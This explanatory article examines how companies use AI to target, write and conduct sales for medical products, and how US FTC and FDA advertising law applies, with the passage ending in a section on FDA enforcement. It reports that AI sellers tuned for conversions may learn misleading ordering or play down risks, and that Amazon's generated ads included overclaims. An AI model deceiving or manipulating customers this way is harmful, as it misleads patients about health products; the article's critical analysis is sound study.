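# AI-optimized persuasion in selling medical products to consumers

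## How medical products are sold to consumers and where AI comes in

Direct-to-consumer advertising promotes medical products to the public instead of to doctors. Most rich countries restrict it for prescription drugs. The United States and New Zealand are the only developed countries that allow it without such limits, according to Public Citizen, an American advocacy group that petitioned for a ban in July 2026. American spending on direct-to-consumer advertising rose from $2.1 billion in 1997 to $9.6 billion in 2016, according to *Pharmaceutical ads in the U.S*, an article in the public health newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist. Companies now use AI to choose who sees an advertisement, to write and test its wording, and to talk with customers, and they adjust these systems to increase sales.

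### Products and sellers

An advertiser's legal duties depend on the class of medical product. Customers need a clinician's approval to get a prescription drug, but not an over-the-counter drug such as an antacid or a cold remedy. A compounded drug is one that a pharmacy or outsourcing facility mixes itself. It may contain the same active ingredient as an approved drug, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, has not approved it. Dietary supplements include vitamins, herbs and powders. Diagnostic products include home test kits, laboratory panels that measure dozens of substances in the blood, and whole-body scans that clinics offer to people with no symptoms.

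Drug manufacturers are the most familiar advertisers, but they usually cannot sell a prescription drug directly from an advertisement. Telehealth companies can come much closer, because they market prescription treatment online and arrange both the remote consultation and the pharmacy. Hims & Hers, a San Francisco company founded in 2017, is among the largest. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, lists brand-name, generic and compounded prescription drugs, over-the-counter drugs and devices, supplements, cosmetics and laboratory tests, so one company can sell nearly the whole range of medical products. In February 2026 it was preparing a Super Bowl commercial promoting laboratory tests and early cancer detection, according to Fitt Insider's *Healthcare Marketing Goes Rogue* (2026).

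Supplement brands and test companies sell in much the same way, usually without a consultation. All of these sellers also work with affiliates, outside marketers who earn money for each sale or customer they bring in, often through their own review pages or videos. Advertising platforms, mainly Meta and Google, sell the ad space and run the software that fills it.

Estimates of advertising spending depend on what is counted. *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from the Video Advertising Bureau, a trade body for television companies, showing that the US pharmaceutical category spent $6.9 billion on television and $18.7 billion on digital advertising in 2025. Fierce Pharma's *2026 forecast* gives a higher estimate for healthcare and pharma together, with $24.8 billion on digital and $7.9 billion on traditional media. The two sources disagree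 on whether television spending fell. The bureau reports a 4% drop, while Fierce Pharma cites data from the measurement firm iSpot showing that drug and over-the-counter brands spent about 16% more on traditional television. Both put digital spending at roughly three times their figure for television or traditional media.

Spending on prescription drug advertising alone is much smaller, at $10.1 billion across all media in 2024, about half of it on television, according to EMARKETER's *Pharma marketers spent more than $10 billion on prescription drug ads*. The larger totals probably include more than consumer advertising for prescription drugs. Over-the-counter brands spent $207.1 million on television in the third quarter of 2025, compared with $1.25 billion for prescription drugs, according to EMARKETER's *Pharma led Q3 national TV ad spending with $1.25 billion on linear*. Totals for supplements,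 diagnostic tests and affiliate commissions are harder to find, partly because private companies and individual marketers do much of that selling and publish no accounts.

For telehealth sellers, company accounts are a better guide than industry totals. Hims & Hers spent $919 million on marketing in 2025, or 39% of its $2,348 million revenue, according to edgar.tools, a site that compiles company filings. That was six times what it spent on technology and development. The company has kept growing since. Gleeson (2026), in *Hims & Hers reports $890.4M Q3 revenue, tightens 2026 outlook*, also reports a net loss of $33 million for that quarter.

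### From first advertisement to purchase

A 44-year-old woman who wants to lose weight might see an advertisement for a weight-loss programme between her friends' photographs on Instagram. She taps it and fills in a short quiz on the seller's page, giving her height, weight and target weight. The page then offers her treatment plans, and she chooses one and enters her card details. A clinician reviews her answers. If the clinician approves, a pharmacy posts the drug, and the seller charges her card again at regular intervals until she cancels.

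In its annual report, Hims & Hers describes its service as running from "customer discovery and purchase" to the telehealth consultation and then to delivery. By the time a clinician looks at the case, the customer has already seen the advertising and decided to buy. Plans renew every 30 to 360 days. By the summer of 2026 the company had nearly 2.9 million subscribers, who brought in an average of $92 a month each, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Hims & Hers (HIMS) Q2 2026* (2026). That revenue explains why a seller will pay a lot to win a subscriber.

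Marketers call this sequence a funnel because some people drop out at every step. A conversion is whichever step the seller wants the customer to take. For a telehealth seller it may be the first payment or the renewal, and for a test company it may be ordering a kit. A drug manufacturer, which has no checkout, may count a patient asking a doctor for a prescription. Conversion tuning means changing a system, by training, prompting or automatic testing, so that more people take that step.

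### Where companies tune AI

The oldest use of AI here is to choose who sees an advertisement. Whenever someone opens Instagram or Facebook, Meta's software has a few thousandths of a second to rank thousands of candidate ads. Meta trains the large model behind this ranking on how people respond to ads and ordinary posts, along with attributes such as age, location and ad format (Meta, 2025). Clicks and conversions are very rare among billions of daily interactions, so the model must also learn from long histories of weaker signals.

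Meta's *From user sequences to scaling laws* (2026) describes the company's current system for choosing ads. One model runs in the background and condenses thousands of a person's past views, clicks and purchases into a stored set of numbers. A second, faster model combines those numbers with fresh signals to score each candidate ad at the moment of display. Histories that mixed several kinds of action gave better predictions than those with only one. Meta credits these and related changes with 6% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. It also found that predictions keep improving steadily as it adds computing power, and it has not yet seen a limit.

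Meta's system learns from who looked, who clicked and who bought. Much of this data comes from sellers' own websites, through tracking code that reports what visitors do there. Mondaq's *Meta's New Advertising Rules* explains that a business Meta places in a sensitive category may no longer send it personal information, such as whether a given person bought a product or put it in an online cart. Search Engine Land's *How to prevent Meta Ads restrictions on health and wellness campaigns* reports that, under one level of restriction, sellers also cannot optimize campaigns for purchases, though they can still optimize for visits to their page and for events they define themselves. A health campaign may therefore target people who are likely to look rather than people who are likely to buy, which makes the optimization less effective. Meta keeps its predictions about individuals and gives the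 seller campaign results, while the woman on Instagram sees the advertisement without being told why it was shown to her.

The second use concerns the words. An ad variant is one of many versions of an advertisement that a company tests against the others, and language models have made variants very cheap. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, has published an unusually full account of the process. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI*, describe Claim Advisor, a tool that came out of the company's beauty care business. (Procter & Gamble also sells over-the-counter medicines such as Vicks, but the paper reports no test on medicines.)

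Claim Advisor builds on a standard market research method in which researchers show a consumer a few product claims, ask which is best and which is worst, and repeat this with new sets until they can score every claim in the pool. Liang and colleagues turned past studies of this kind into 300 worked examples and put them in the prompt of a commercial language model. In some examples, the task was to write a claim that would beat those ranked second to sixth. In others, the input was the five claims closest in meaning to the winner. They also trained a smaller model on about 100,000 past choices to simulate consumers' choices and screen new claims before any real person saw them. This model ranked claims closer to the real order than GPT-4o did.

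They then ran three rounds of 30 claims each. Human experts wrote the first round, and consumers' choices placed 20% of those claims in the "highly appealing" band. Claim Advisor used those results to write the second round, and 33% of the claims reached that band. In the third round, all 30 did.

The experiment shows a model learning consumer taste within two rounds, but that last figure does not really show that the final claims were five times as appealing as the experts' claims. A claim's score is the share of its appearances in which consumers picked it as the best. If the claims in a round compete only with one another and people choose among five at a time, the scores must average one in five, however good or bad the claims are. All 30 can then pass a fixed threshold by being about equally attractive, and Liang and colleagues mention elsewhere that heavy prompting made the model's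 claims repetitive.

The tool selects claims for their appeal to consumers, and evidence comes in later, when the winning claims go through technical tests and legal review before they reach a package. The tool can also retrieve old claims that lawyers have already approved. In a large company with a legal department, the tests and review are a serious filter, but a small supplement brand or an affiliate can build a similar tool from off-the-shelf models and skip them.

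*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that takes a search term, looks up matching products, and has a language model write a dozen headlines and three descriptions specifically for that term. In a randomized test on 10,000 search terms, these ads drew 8% more clicks on phones and 9% more on desktop computers than template ads. The search engine also showed them more often, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to the ads matching its preferred style. The share of viewers who clicked did not change significantly, so the extra clicks seem to have come mostly from the ads being shown more often.

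Liu and colleagues also had people review 150,000 of the generated ads. Reviewers rejected 2.79%, about one in seven of them for "over claim". That makes close to 600 exaggerated ads, though the system sold ordinary retail goods and its designers were trying to prevent exaggeration. To save money, Liu and colleagues then built an automatic reviewer that cost one two-hundredth as much. It agreed with people on almost 90% of ads but let through more than half of those people had rejected. It scores ads for relevance and generality, and its closest check on truth is a comparison with the product's own listing. That may be enough for a water bottle, but a supplement's listing may be where the unsupported claim began.

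The marketing team sees all the variants and how each performed, but doctors, regulators and customers usually see only one and have no way of knowing which others the seller tried or why it chose that one.

The third use is the sales conversation. An AI seller is a chatbot or voice agent that tries to sell to a customer by talking with her. Companies usually build one by giving a language model product information and instructions, letting it talk to customers, and recording which conversations end in a conversion. They can then compare two sets of instructions on live traffic and keep the better one, or train the model further on the conversations that worked. Both methods use the outcome of the whole exchange, including how the AI seller handled the customer's objections. Only the company has all the transcripts. Because each conversation happens once, there is no public advertisement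 to inspect, and a customer has only the transcript of her own conversation.

Companies publish much less about this than about targeting or copywriting, and the clearest example from health selling concerns customers who have already bought. EMARKETER's *Hims & Hers adds clinician-backed AI guidance to keep GLP-1 members engaged* reports that in 2026 the company added AI guidance for people on its weight-loss drugs to keep them engaged. In a subscription business, such care is hard to separate from selling, because the company records a renewal whether a patient got good advice about nausea or was talked out of cancelling. There is demand for such conversations. In EMARKETER's May 2026 survey, 49% of Americans who use AI for personal guidance gave health and wellness as a reason, more than gave any other.

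Many things that raise conversions are harmless or useful, but a conversion count does not distinguish persuasion from manipulation or deception. Persuasion influences people through reasons and evidence they can weigh. Manipulation influences them by bypassing or misleading their reasoning, for instance by stirring up shame about their bodies just before the payment page. Deception produces a false belief, either through a false statement or through true statements that together give a false impression.

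### Why health purchases are unusual

Many medical products are what economists call credence goods, meaning that buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them. Colds end and most back pain eases without treatment. People also tend to buy a remedy when they feel worst, so they are likely to improve somewhat whatever they take. A company selling a useless lozenge can therefore collect honest testimonials. Preventive products are even harder to judge, because someone who takes a heart supplement will never find out whether it prevented a heart attack. A scan that finds a small shadow may save a patient's life or lead to a pointless biopsy, and the patient often cannot tell which happened.

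Consumers can judge for themselves whether some products work. Weight loss shows on the scales, and a man knows whether an erection drug worked. But they can't tell from their own use whether a drug has rare side effects or whether a compounded drug is well made. Hims & Hers says that most of its first-time customers are seeking treatment for their condition for the first time, so they have little to compare it with.

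In most markets, returns, complaints and lost repeat business gradually shift sales toward products that work. This effect is weak when buyers cannot judge whether a remedy works, so an AI system tuned on purchases and renewals gets little feedback that would lead it to stop promoting the remedy, even if it doesn't work.

Consumers need a clinician's approval to buy some medical products. A manufacturer's advertisement for such a product sends the viewer to a doctor, who can refuse to prescribe it. In telehealth, the seller also arranges access to the clinician. Many US states bar companies from practising medicine, so Hims & Hers contracts with physician-owned medical groups that keep sole control of clinical decisions. The company also helped set up those groups, runs their billing and records, and is the only channel through which they see patients. The contracts don't show whether this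 arrangement makes the clinicians more willing to prescribe. The company's American customers pay for themselves, so there is no insurer to question a prescription.

The check varies in strength. Some states require a live conversation, while others let a clinician decide from an online questionnaire. Britain and Canada restrict the use of questionnaires for weight-loss drugs and certain high-risk medicines, and require stronger proof of identity and a fuller assessment. No one screens supplement purchases, so a customer who believes an advertisement can have the bottle the next day.

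## What the law requires of a health advertisement

American companies can run almost any health advertisement without showing it to a regulator first, but agencies can act afterwards against sellers who break the law. Every health advertisement must be truthful, and the seller must have evidence for its claims before running it. Advertisers of prescription drugs must also present the risks. Congress and the FDA wrote that requirement with drug manufacturers in mind, and lawyers disagree about how much of it applies to telehealth companies.

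### The rule for every product

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and Section 12 prohibits false advertisements for foods, drugs, devices, services and cosmetics. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces both. In 2022 its staff published the *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which uses 52 examples to explain how these sections apply to supplements, over-the-counter drugs, diagnostic tests and health apps. The guidance has no legal force of its own, but it draws on more than 200 cases settled or decided since 1998.

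FTC staff start with an advertisement's net impression, which is what the whole advertisement leads a reasonable person to believe. They consider the product's name and the pictures as well as the words. In one example, an advertisement for a herbal supplement called "Cold Away" mentions only a healthy nose and throat in winter, but shows people sneezing. The staff treat that as a claim to prevent colds, so the seller needs evidence that the product does. The seller's intentions don't matter. The advertisement doesn't have to mislead most people either, since the Commission has found it enough for 10% to 22% of people to be misled.

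Adding a disclaimer seldom makes a misleading claim acceptable. FTC staff expect any necessary qualification to be hard to miss, so they object to putting it behind a hyperlink. They also consider words like "may", "promising" or "preliminary" weak qualifiers, because consumers tend to read them as praise for the product.

The seller then needs "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for each claim. The FTC defines this as research that qualified experts have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. There must also be enough good research to show that the claim is true, given everything else known. For a health benefit, FTC staff say this generally means randomized controlled trials in people. The trials should test a similar product at a similar dose in people like the intended customers, and show a benefit large enough to matter to them.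 Testimonials and customer surveys are never enough, even when they are honest. The FTC is deliberately stricter about claims that buyers cannot check for themselves, as with most of the credence goods described earlier.

Some lawyers who advise advertisers think the staff have overstated the law. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* argues that human trials are the most reliable support but not the only acceptable kind, and that since about 2010 the agency has tried to hold ordinary products to the standard for drugs. The disagreement matters most for foods and vitamins, where long trials are expensive. The guidance accepts high-quality observational studies in a few cases, when experts also accept them and trials are not feasible. Under either reading, the seller must have the evidence before the advertisement runs.

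### Prescription drugs

Congress put the FDA in charge of prescription drug advertising in 1962. For most other health products, a 1971 agreement between the FDA and the FTC gives the FDA the lead on labels and the FTC the lead on advertising.

The FDA's main tool is the ban on misbranded drugs. If a manufacturer's advertisement breaks the rules, the drug itself becomes misbranded, and shipping it across state lines is illegal. The detailed requirements are in Title 21, Part 202 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An advertisement may not suggest any use outside the drug's approved label. It must give a true statement of the drug's effectiveness, side effects and contraindications, which are the reasons a person should not take it. It must also present risks and benefits with comparable depth, detail and prominence, a requirement called fair balance. A misleading statement still breaks the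 rules even if another part of the advertisement is accurate.

A print advertisement must include a "brief summary" (often a full page of small type) covering each side effect and contraindication on the label. That is too much to read aloud in a television commercial, so the regulations allow a broadcast advertisement to give only the most important risks, which the FDA calls the major statement, if the company makes "adequate provision" for viewers to get the full label. In 1997 the FDA explained how to do this, for instance with a telephone number, a website and a reference to a print advertisement, which made drug commercials practical. The FDA now plans to propose ending the adequate provision option, and *Coming Soon* (Levy and Wasserstein, 2026) gives December 2026 as the likely publication date.

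A 2023 rule tightened the requirements for the major statement in television and radio commercials. The risks must be in plain language and as easy to hear as the rest of the commercial, and on television they must appear as speech and text at the same time. Nothing else on screen or in the soundtrack may interfere with them. Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* (2026) reports that the FDA has recently paid more attention to such effects, judging music, pacing and imagery along with the words in its latest letters to drug companies.

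The FDA does not normally approve these advertisements beforehand, although a company may ask for comments. Companies with approved drugs must send the FDA every promotional piece when they first publish it (21 CFR 314.81(b)(3)(i), cited in FDA, 2014; Mintz, *A Guide to the FDA's Proposed Social Media Guidance*, 2014). The FDA therefore has a file of what these manufacturers have told the public, but it has no such file for supplements, tests or compounded drugs.

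### Why telehealth sellers said the drug rules missed them

Section 502(n) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a drug's "manufacturer, packer, or distributor" to summarize the drug's risks in advertisements. A telehealth platform typically introduces customers to independent clinicians, who write prescriptions that independent pharmacies fill. The platform is therefore arguably none of the three and has no duty to mention side effects. Foley & Lardner's *Telehealth Companies and Social Media Influencers May Face New FDA Laws* (2025) adds that telehealth companies also fall outside the definition of a "firm" in the FDA's guidance documents. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, said that the agency lacked the legal authority to regulate these advertisements.

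Compounded drugs are exempt from most of the FDA's consumer advertising rules, according to *FDA Takes Aim At Drug Ads* (2026) by Polsinelli, a law firm that advises health companies. They also have no FDA-approved label, so an advertisement has no official list of uses and risks to summarize.

A Hims & Hers commercial at the 2025 Super Bowl promoted the company's weight-loss drugs without listing any side effects (Perrone, 2025, *FDA takes aim at telehealth companies*). That September, FDA commissioner Marty Makary called the commercial "brazen" in a medical journal. But the warning letter the FDA sent the company that month did not mention the commercial or fair balance. According to Polsinelli, the FDA objected in the letter only to website claims that the compounded drugs were equivalent to approved ones.

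The FDA had chosen provisions that apply regardless of who counts as a manufacturer. FDA's *directmeds.com, Inc. dba DirectMeds* (2025), a letter to another telehealth company, cites two of them. Under section 502(a), any drug is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading. Under section 502(bb), a compounded drug is also misbranded if its advertising or promotion is false or misleading. The FDA considered even the claim "contains the same active ingredient" misleading, because it implied that the compounded product was the same as the approved one.

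No court has tested this approach. A warning letter is not a final decision, so a company usually cannot sue over it. The FDA has also not formally explained why telehealth platforms fall under its authority. Polsinelli suggests that the agency may be treating the platform, clinicians and pharmacy as a single enterprise. Foley & Lardner set out the industry's argument in 2025 but later cautioned clients in *GLP‑1 Compliance* that online prescribing and delivery can make a company a "manufacturer" or "distributor". That seems especially plausible for a seller that owns its pharmacy.

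The FDA's position looks strong when a seller makes a false claim about a compounded drug, but weaker when the seller only leaves out the risks. A Senate bill from February 2025 would settle the point by amending section 502(n) so that "manufacturer, packer, or distributor" includes those who issue certain advertisements (Congressional Record, 2025). Its sponsors described it as closing a loophole, which suggests they doubted the current wording was enough. Telehealth companies have remained subject to the FTC's general rule throughout the dispute.

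### Supplements and tests

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets a company put a structure/function claim on a supplement label without FDA approval. Such a claim describes how the product supports normal body functions, for example "helps maintain healthy joints". The company must have evidence for the claim, notify the FDA within 30 days of starting to market the product with it, and print a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the supplement is not meant to diagnose, cure or prevent illness. If the label claims to treat a disease, the FDA can regard the supplement as an unapproved drug.

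Many sellers copy the disclaimer into their advertisements, apparently thinking it protects them. The FTC staff write that the 1994 act has no effect on advertising law and that the disclaimer cannot cure a deceptive advertisement. If an advertisement says a supplement "maintains joint health" and shows an old woman putting aside her walker and dancing, it is probably claiming that the supplement relieves arthritis, even if it includes the disclaimer.

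A test kit that customers use and read at home is a medical device, and most such kits need FDA clearance or approval. Many of the blood panels sold to consumers depend instead on laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs itself. The FDA long chose not to enforce its device requirements for most of these tests. In 2024 it issued a rule to phase in those requirements, but in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, holding that the tests are professional services, not devices. The FDA did not appeal, and that September it restored the earlier wording of its regulations.

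Federal inspectors still check such laboratories under a separate law, administered by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. They check whether the laboratory measures a substance accurately, but not whether the result tells a tired customer anything useful. The main federal restraint on claims that a test is useful is the FTC's advertising rule.

| Product | Advertising: lead agency | Product or label: lead agency | What the seller files about its claims |
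|---|---|---|---|
| Approved prescription drug | FDA | FDA | Every promotional piece, at first publication |
| Compounded drug | FDA for false or misleading claims; FTC | FDA, with state pharmacy boards | Nothing routinely |
| Over-the-counter drug | FTC | FDA | Nothing routinely |
| Supplement | FTC | FDA | Notice of structure/function claims on the label |
| Home test kit | FTC for most | FDA | Advertisements: nothing; the FDA reviews claims when it clears a kit |
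| Laboratory-developed test | FTC | Medicare agency inspects the laboratory | Nothing to the FDA in most cases |

### One claim on four products

Suppose four companies want to reach people who feel tired. Three each advertise a product as "shown to restore your energy", and the fourth sells a blood test that "finds why you are tired".

The first product is a thyroid hormone tablet that the FDA has approved for people with an underactive thyroid, which often causes tiredness. The claim is too broad because it suggests that the drug helps tired people in general, while the label covers only those with the thyroid condition. The manufacturer could probably claim that the drug improves energy in patients with an underactive thyroid if well-controlled trials had measured energy in such patients and found a real improvement. A television commercial would then need the major statement and directions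 to the full label, and a magazine advertisement would need the brief summary. The company could not avoid these requirements by running a "reminder" advertisement that gives only the drug's name, because the FDA bars those for drugs with its most serious type of warning. Thyroid tablets carry such a warning against using them to lose weight.

The second product is a compounded thyroid hormone from a telehealth company. "Shown" implies that research has proved the benefit, but the research will almost always have tested the approved tablet. The FDA tells telehealth companies not to describe a compounded drug as clinically proven to produce the same result as the approved one. The company would therefore need trials of its own mixture, which compounders rarely run. Its duty to warn is lighter, or at least less certain, because no regulation clearly requires it to list the risks. Its ad can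 therefore carry fewer warnings than one for the approved drug, even though the FDA has not checked the compounded version. The company still must not mislead by omission, and the FDA noted in its DirectMeds letter that playing down risks may also count as misbranding.

The third is a supplement of vitamins and minerals. On the label, "restore your energy" could pass as a structure/function claim, with the notice and the disclaimer, as long as nothing nearby suggests an illness such as thyroid disease. In an advertisement, the FTC rule applies, and the word "shown" raises the standard of proof. The company needs a good trial of this formula, or one close to it, in people like its customers. Trials of each ingredient separately may not be enough, because ingredients can act differently together. In a similar example from the FTC staff, a supplement relieves fatigue caused by a mineral deficiency,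 but fewer than 2% of the people who see the advertisement have that deficiency, so the seller must make clear that only they are likely to benefit. The seller doesn't have to list side effects, but must disclose a significant danger, for example that daily use of an ingredient raises blood pressure, even if the advertisement doesn't mention safety.

"Finds why you are tired" promises a diagnosis. To support it, the company would need studies in tired people showing how often its panel identifies the cause. Evidence that the panel measures iron or thyroid hormone accurately would not be enough. A panel can also produce abnormal results that are unrelated to the tiredness. Laboratories commonly set the normal range to include 95% of healthy people, so if a panel has 50 independent measures, a healthy customer has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of falling outside at least one range. Real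 measures overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat. Nearly every customer may therefore receive an abnormal result, and many will believe that it explains how they feel. No regulation prescribes a warning here, but the general rule against misleading omissions would probably require the seller to explain that many tired people have normal results and that an abnormal result may not be the cause.

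### When the words differ for every customer

All of these rules developed around advertisements that many people see in the same form. An AI seller writes a new pitch for each customer, and may give the tired woman from the last example reasons to buy that it gives nobody else.

A company that uses an AI seller is the advertiser. The FTC's definition of advertising covers statements on the internet and in other digital content, and its staff judge an advertisement by what customers understand from it, whatever the company meant. A company therefore can't defend a false claim by showing that no employee wrote it. None of the 52 examples in the guidance involves a seller that converses with customers, but the principle doesn't depend on the medium. A Canadian tribunal took the same view in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for what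 it said.

A company must also have evidence for a health claim before making it, which is demanding when an AI system improvises its answers. If a customer asks whether a supplement will help with her hot flushes and the AI seller says yes, the company has made a health claim and needed the evidence before the conversation began. The safest design limits the system to claims that somebody has already checked. Drug marketers have begun to work this way with written material. *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Virginia Foley, a compliance consultant who builds advertisements and emails from small, self-contained messages that can be used in many formats. Even then, the order and emphasis of the messages can mislead, and a system tuned for sales may learn which order sells best.

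It is much less clear whether the advertisement is a single message, the whole conversation, or the instructions that produce thousands of conversations. Suppose the AI seller mentions a side effect in its third message and spends the next twenty explaining how well customers feel. Read alone, the third message is a proper warning, but the whole conversation might leave the customer believing the drug is harmless. Existing rules favour judging the whole conversation, because net impression covers everything the customer sees, and the FDA's regulations do not let true information in one place excuse a misleading passage in another. But when the FTC asks whether a sizeable minority of consumers took away a false belief, it assumes that they all saw the same thing. With an AI seller, each consumer may see a different text. The agency could probably examine a sample of transcripts and treat the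 system's general conduct as a deceptive "practice", a term already in Section 5. That is an inference from the statute, and the guidance does not address it.

Another open question is whether an AI seller must tailor its warnings to what a customer tells it. In one FTC example, a herbal sleep aid is safe alone but weakens common drugs for anxiety and depression, and the seller must disclose this to everyone. A customer may tell an AI seller that she takes one of those drugs. The FTC judges an advertisement from the standpoint of its intended audience, which here is one person. On a natural reading, the seller would have to warn her directly, and a general notice at the top of the chat would not be enough. Neither agency has adopted that reading in its published guidance.

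One difficulty in applying the FDA's rules to a manufacturer's AI seller is determining which disclosures it must make. The regulations list "telephone communication systems" among broadcast media, so a voice agent that discusses a drug by telephone appears to need to give the customer the major statement during the call. A text chat on the drug's website is harder to classify. An advertisement needs the brief summary, while promotional labelling needs the full prescribing information, according to the slides for FDA's *Rx Promos Webinar June 2024* (2024).

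Filing is harder because the manufacturer must submit promotional material when it first publishes it, and every conversation with an AI seller is in some sense a first publication. The closest official guidance is a January 2014 FDA draft, *Fulfilling Regulatory Requirements for Postmarketing Submissions of Interactive Promotional Media*. It covers blogs, social networks and similar places where companies and the public exchange messages, and Arent Fox's *FAQs on FDA’s New Draft Social Media Guidance* lists chat rooms among them. For sites that the FDA cannot freely visit, the draft recommends that a company submit all content related to the discussion, with monthly screenshots, according to Mondaq's *Keeping FDA Up to Date on Your Drug Company's Social Media Activity*. If the same recommendation applied to private chats, which resemble such sites, a company whose AI seller held 5,000 conversations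 a day would have to submit about 150,000 transcripts a month, full of customers' medical details, and the FDA would struggle to read them. The company might instead submit the approved messages and the system's instructions, but the FDA has not said whether that would satisfy the rule.

The draft has not been finalized, according to *OPDP Regulatory Information*, the FDA's list of promotional rules. The list includes no guidance on AI. Jason Cober, who worked at the FDA for 17 years, told a conference in March 2026 that companies have to infer what the agency thinks about AI in drug promotion, Eglovitch reports.

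The filing rule covers only companies with approved drugs, so other sellers have almost nothing to file. No general federal rule requires a supplement brand or a test company to keep its sales chats. For telephone sales, however, the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule requires covered sellers to keep call records and a copy of each "substantially different" script for five years, but it does not require them to record every conversation. An AI voice agent may have no script beyond its instructions, and the rule's wording does not settle whether those count as a script.

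The FTC holds responsible everyone who takes a direct part in deceptive marketing or has the authority to control it. In one of its examples, a supplement company pays a blogger for a review, and the blogger writes that the product cures acid reflux. The company never made that claim itself and has no evidence for it, but it is liable for the blogger's statement. The blogger must also disclose the payment. The result should be the same if an affiliate uses a chatbot instead of a blog. Affiliate networks can be liable too. In 2016 a federal appeals court held LeadClick, which recruited and managed affiliates, responsible for fake news sites that its affiliates used to sell weight-loss products. The liability of a firm that only supplies the language model is less certain, because it may know nothing about the product and have no control over the pitch.

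The FDA's rule is narrower. It covers an advertisement that a manufacturer, packer or distributor issues "or causes to be issued", so a drug company is still covered if it hires an agency to run the bot. If an affiliate runs the bot for a telehealth company, the rule's reach is less clear. It has long been disputed whether a telehealth company is a manufacturer, packer or distributor, and the affiliate is a step further removed from the drug. The FTC can pursue both for a false claim, but it is doubtful whether either has to give the customer the full list of the drug's risks.

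## Four views of whether the law is enough

Nearly everyone who writes about medical advertising agrees that false health claims should be illegal, as they already are in the United States. They disagree about how much harm remains. Defenders of present law think there is little and that advertising helps patients. The FDA's leaders say the rules are mostly sound but that the agency enforced them too little. Critics of AI advertising say those rules suit messages that are the same for everyone, and that extra legal duties should apply to systems that adapt to each person. A fourth group would ban prescription drug advertising to the public.

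Most of these people write about television commercials or about ads inside general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their arguments have to be extended somewhat to cover a company's own AI seller, and some are easier to extend than others.

### Present law is enough

In *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (2026), George Mason University law professor Todd Zywicki defends the present rules. He thinks patients and their doctors should make treatment decisions and that patients need information to do so. Commercials can tell them about treatments they may not have known existed. He opposes the FDA's plan to end adequate provision because he expects that commercials listing every risk would be too long to afford, and that any still on the air would contain too much medical jargon to help anyone.

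Zywicki also warned in November 2026, when he expected Democrats to control the next Congress, that the FDA's rule would give them a template for restricting advertising by other lawful industries they dislike. He adds that the Supreme Court has protected commercial speech for fifty years. *FDA's Crackdown On Drug Ads Conflicts With Precedent* (Cope, Griffin and Cho, 2026) also objects to the agency's enforcement campaign on legal grounds.

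Dan Troy (2025), a former FDA chief counsel who later became general counsel of a drug company, calls drug advertising "already the most heavily regulated form of commercial speech in America". He points out that commercials include long lists of side effects because federal rules require them. He says policymakers in Washington revive the idea of restricting these advertisements every few years, usually in the name of saving money or protecting patients.

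The advocacy group Public Citizen sets out other arguments made by defenders of drug advertising, in order to rebut them, in its *Citizen Petition to Ban Direct-To-Consumer (DTC) Advertising of Human Prescription Drugs* (2026). One is that patients cannot get a prescription drug just because they saw an advertisement, since a clinician must first decide that it suits them. Another is that advertisements send people to the doctor, who may find an undiagnosed illness. Some defenders also say that advertising encourages patients to keep taking their medicine.

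The case for leaving the law alone applies fairly easily to AI, since a company is already legally responsible for the health claims its software makes, which gives it a reason to check them. Defenders of current law could add that an AI seller may inform customers better than a commercial does, because customers can ask it questions, such as whether a drug is safe to take with their blood pressure tablets.

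Industry groups have money at stake as well as the principle. Specialists interviewed for *Experts*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for drug and device regulation, say that drug companies, advertising associations and broadcasters will probably fight the FDA's planned rule. Coats (2026) notes in *FDA Prepares An 'Economically Significant' Change for Radio* that drugs are the largest advertising category on American radio. Rijo reports that, according to figures from the Video Advertising Bureau, the television trade body, 98% of 212 FDA warning letters concerned digital channels, mostly drug brands' own websites. Broadcasters can use that to argue that the FDA is about to burden television for problems it finds online. But the FDA chooses where to look, and companies publish far more separate pieces online than on television, so the count doesn't show which medium misleads people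 more.

These groups mostly want regulators to show restraint. They want the FDA to keep its adequate provision rule, and they accept that agencies should pursue false claims case by case.

Their argument is strongest for an approved drug, which has an official label and usually a doctor who doesn't work with the seller. It is weaker for a telehealth company's compounded drug, and the point about clinicians does not apply to supplements.

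Liability also deters a company only if its managers expect someone to notice the violation. The case for relying on present law would therefore be much weaker if evidence showed that tuning an AI seller to increase sales leads it to make misleading claims that no employee wrote or knew about. The case would also be much weaker if evidence showed that agencies catch only a small share of violations, or that advertising mostly adds treatment for people who gain little from it.

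### The law is sound but needs enforcing

In September 2025 President Trump directed the FDA to enforce existing drug advertising rules and ensure that advertisements are truthful, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct to Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising*. The FDA then announced that it was sending thousands of letters telling companies to remove misleading advertisements, and about 100 cease-and-desist letters to specific companies. About six months later, when the agency warned 30 telehealth companies about compounded weight-loss drugs, Marty Makary, then the commissioner, declared "a new era". By the FDA's count, it had sent more letters in those months than in the preceding decade. Most were probably general notices, since FDA Law Blog's *Bipartisan Push for FDA “Pre-Review” of DTC Drug Ads* counts well over a hundred formal warning and untitled letters.

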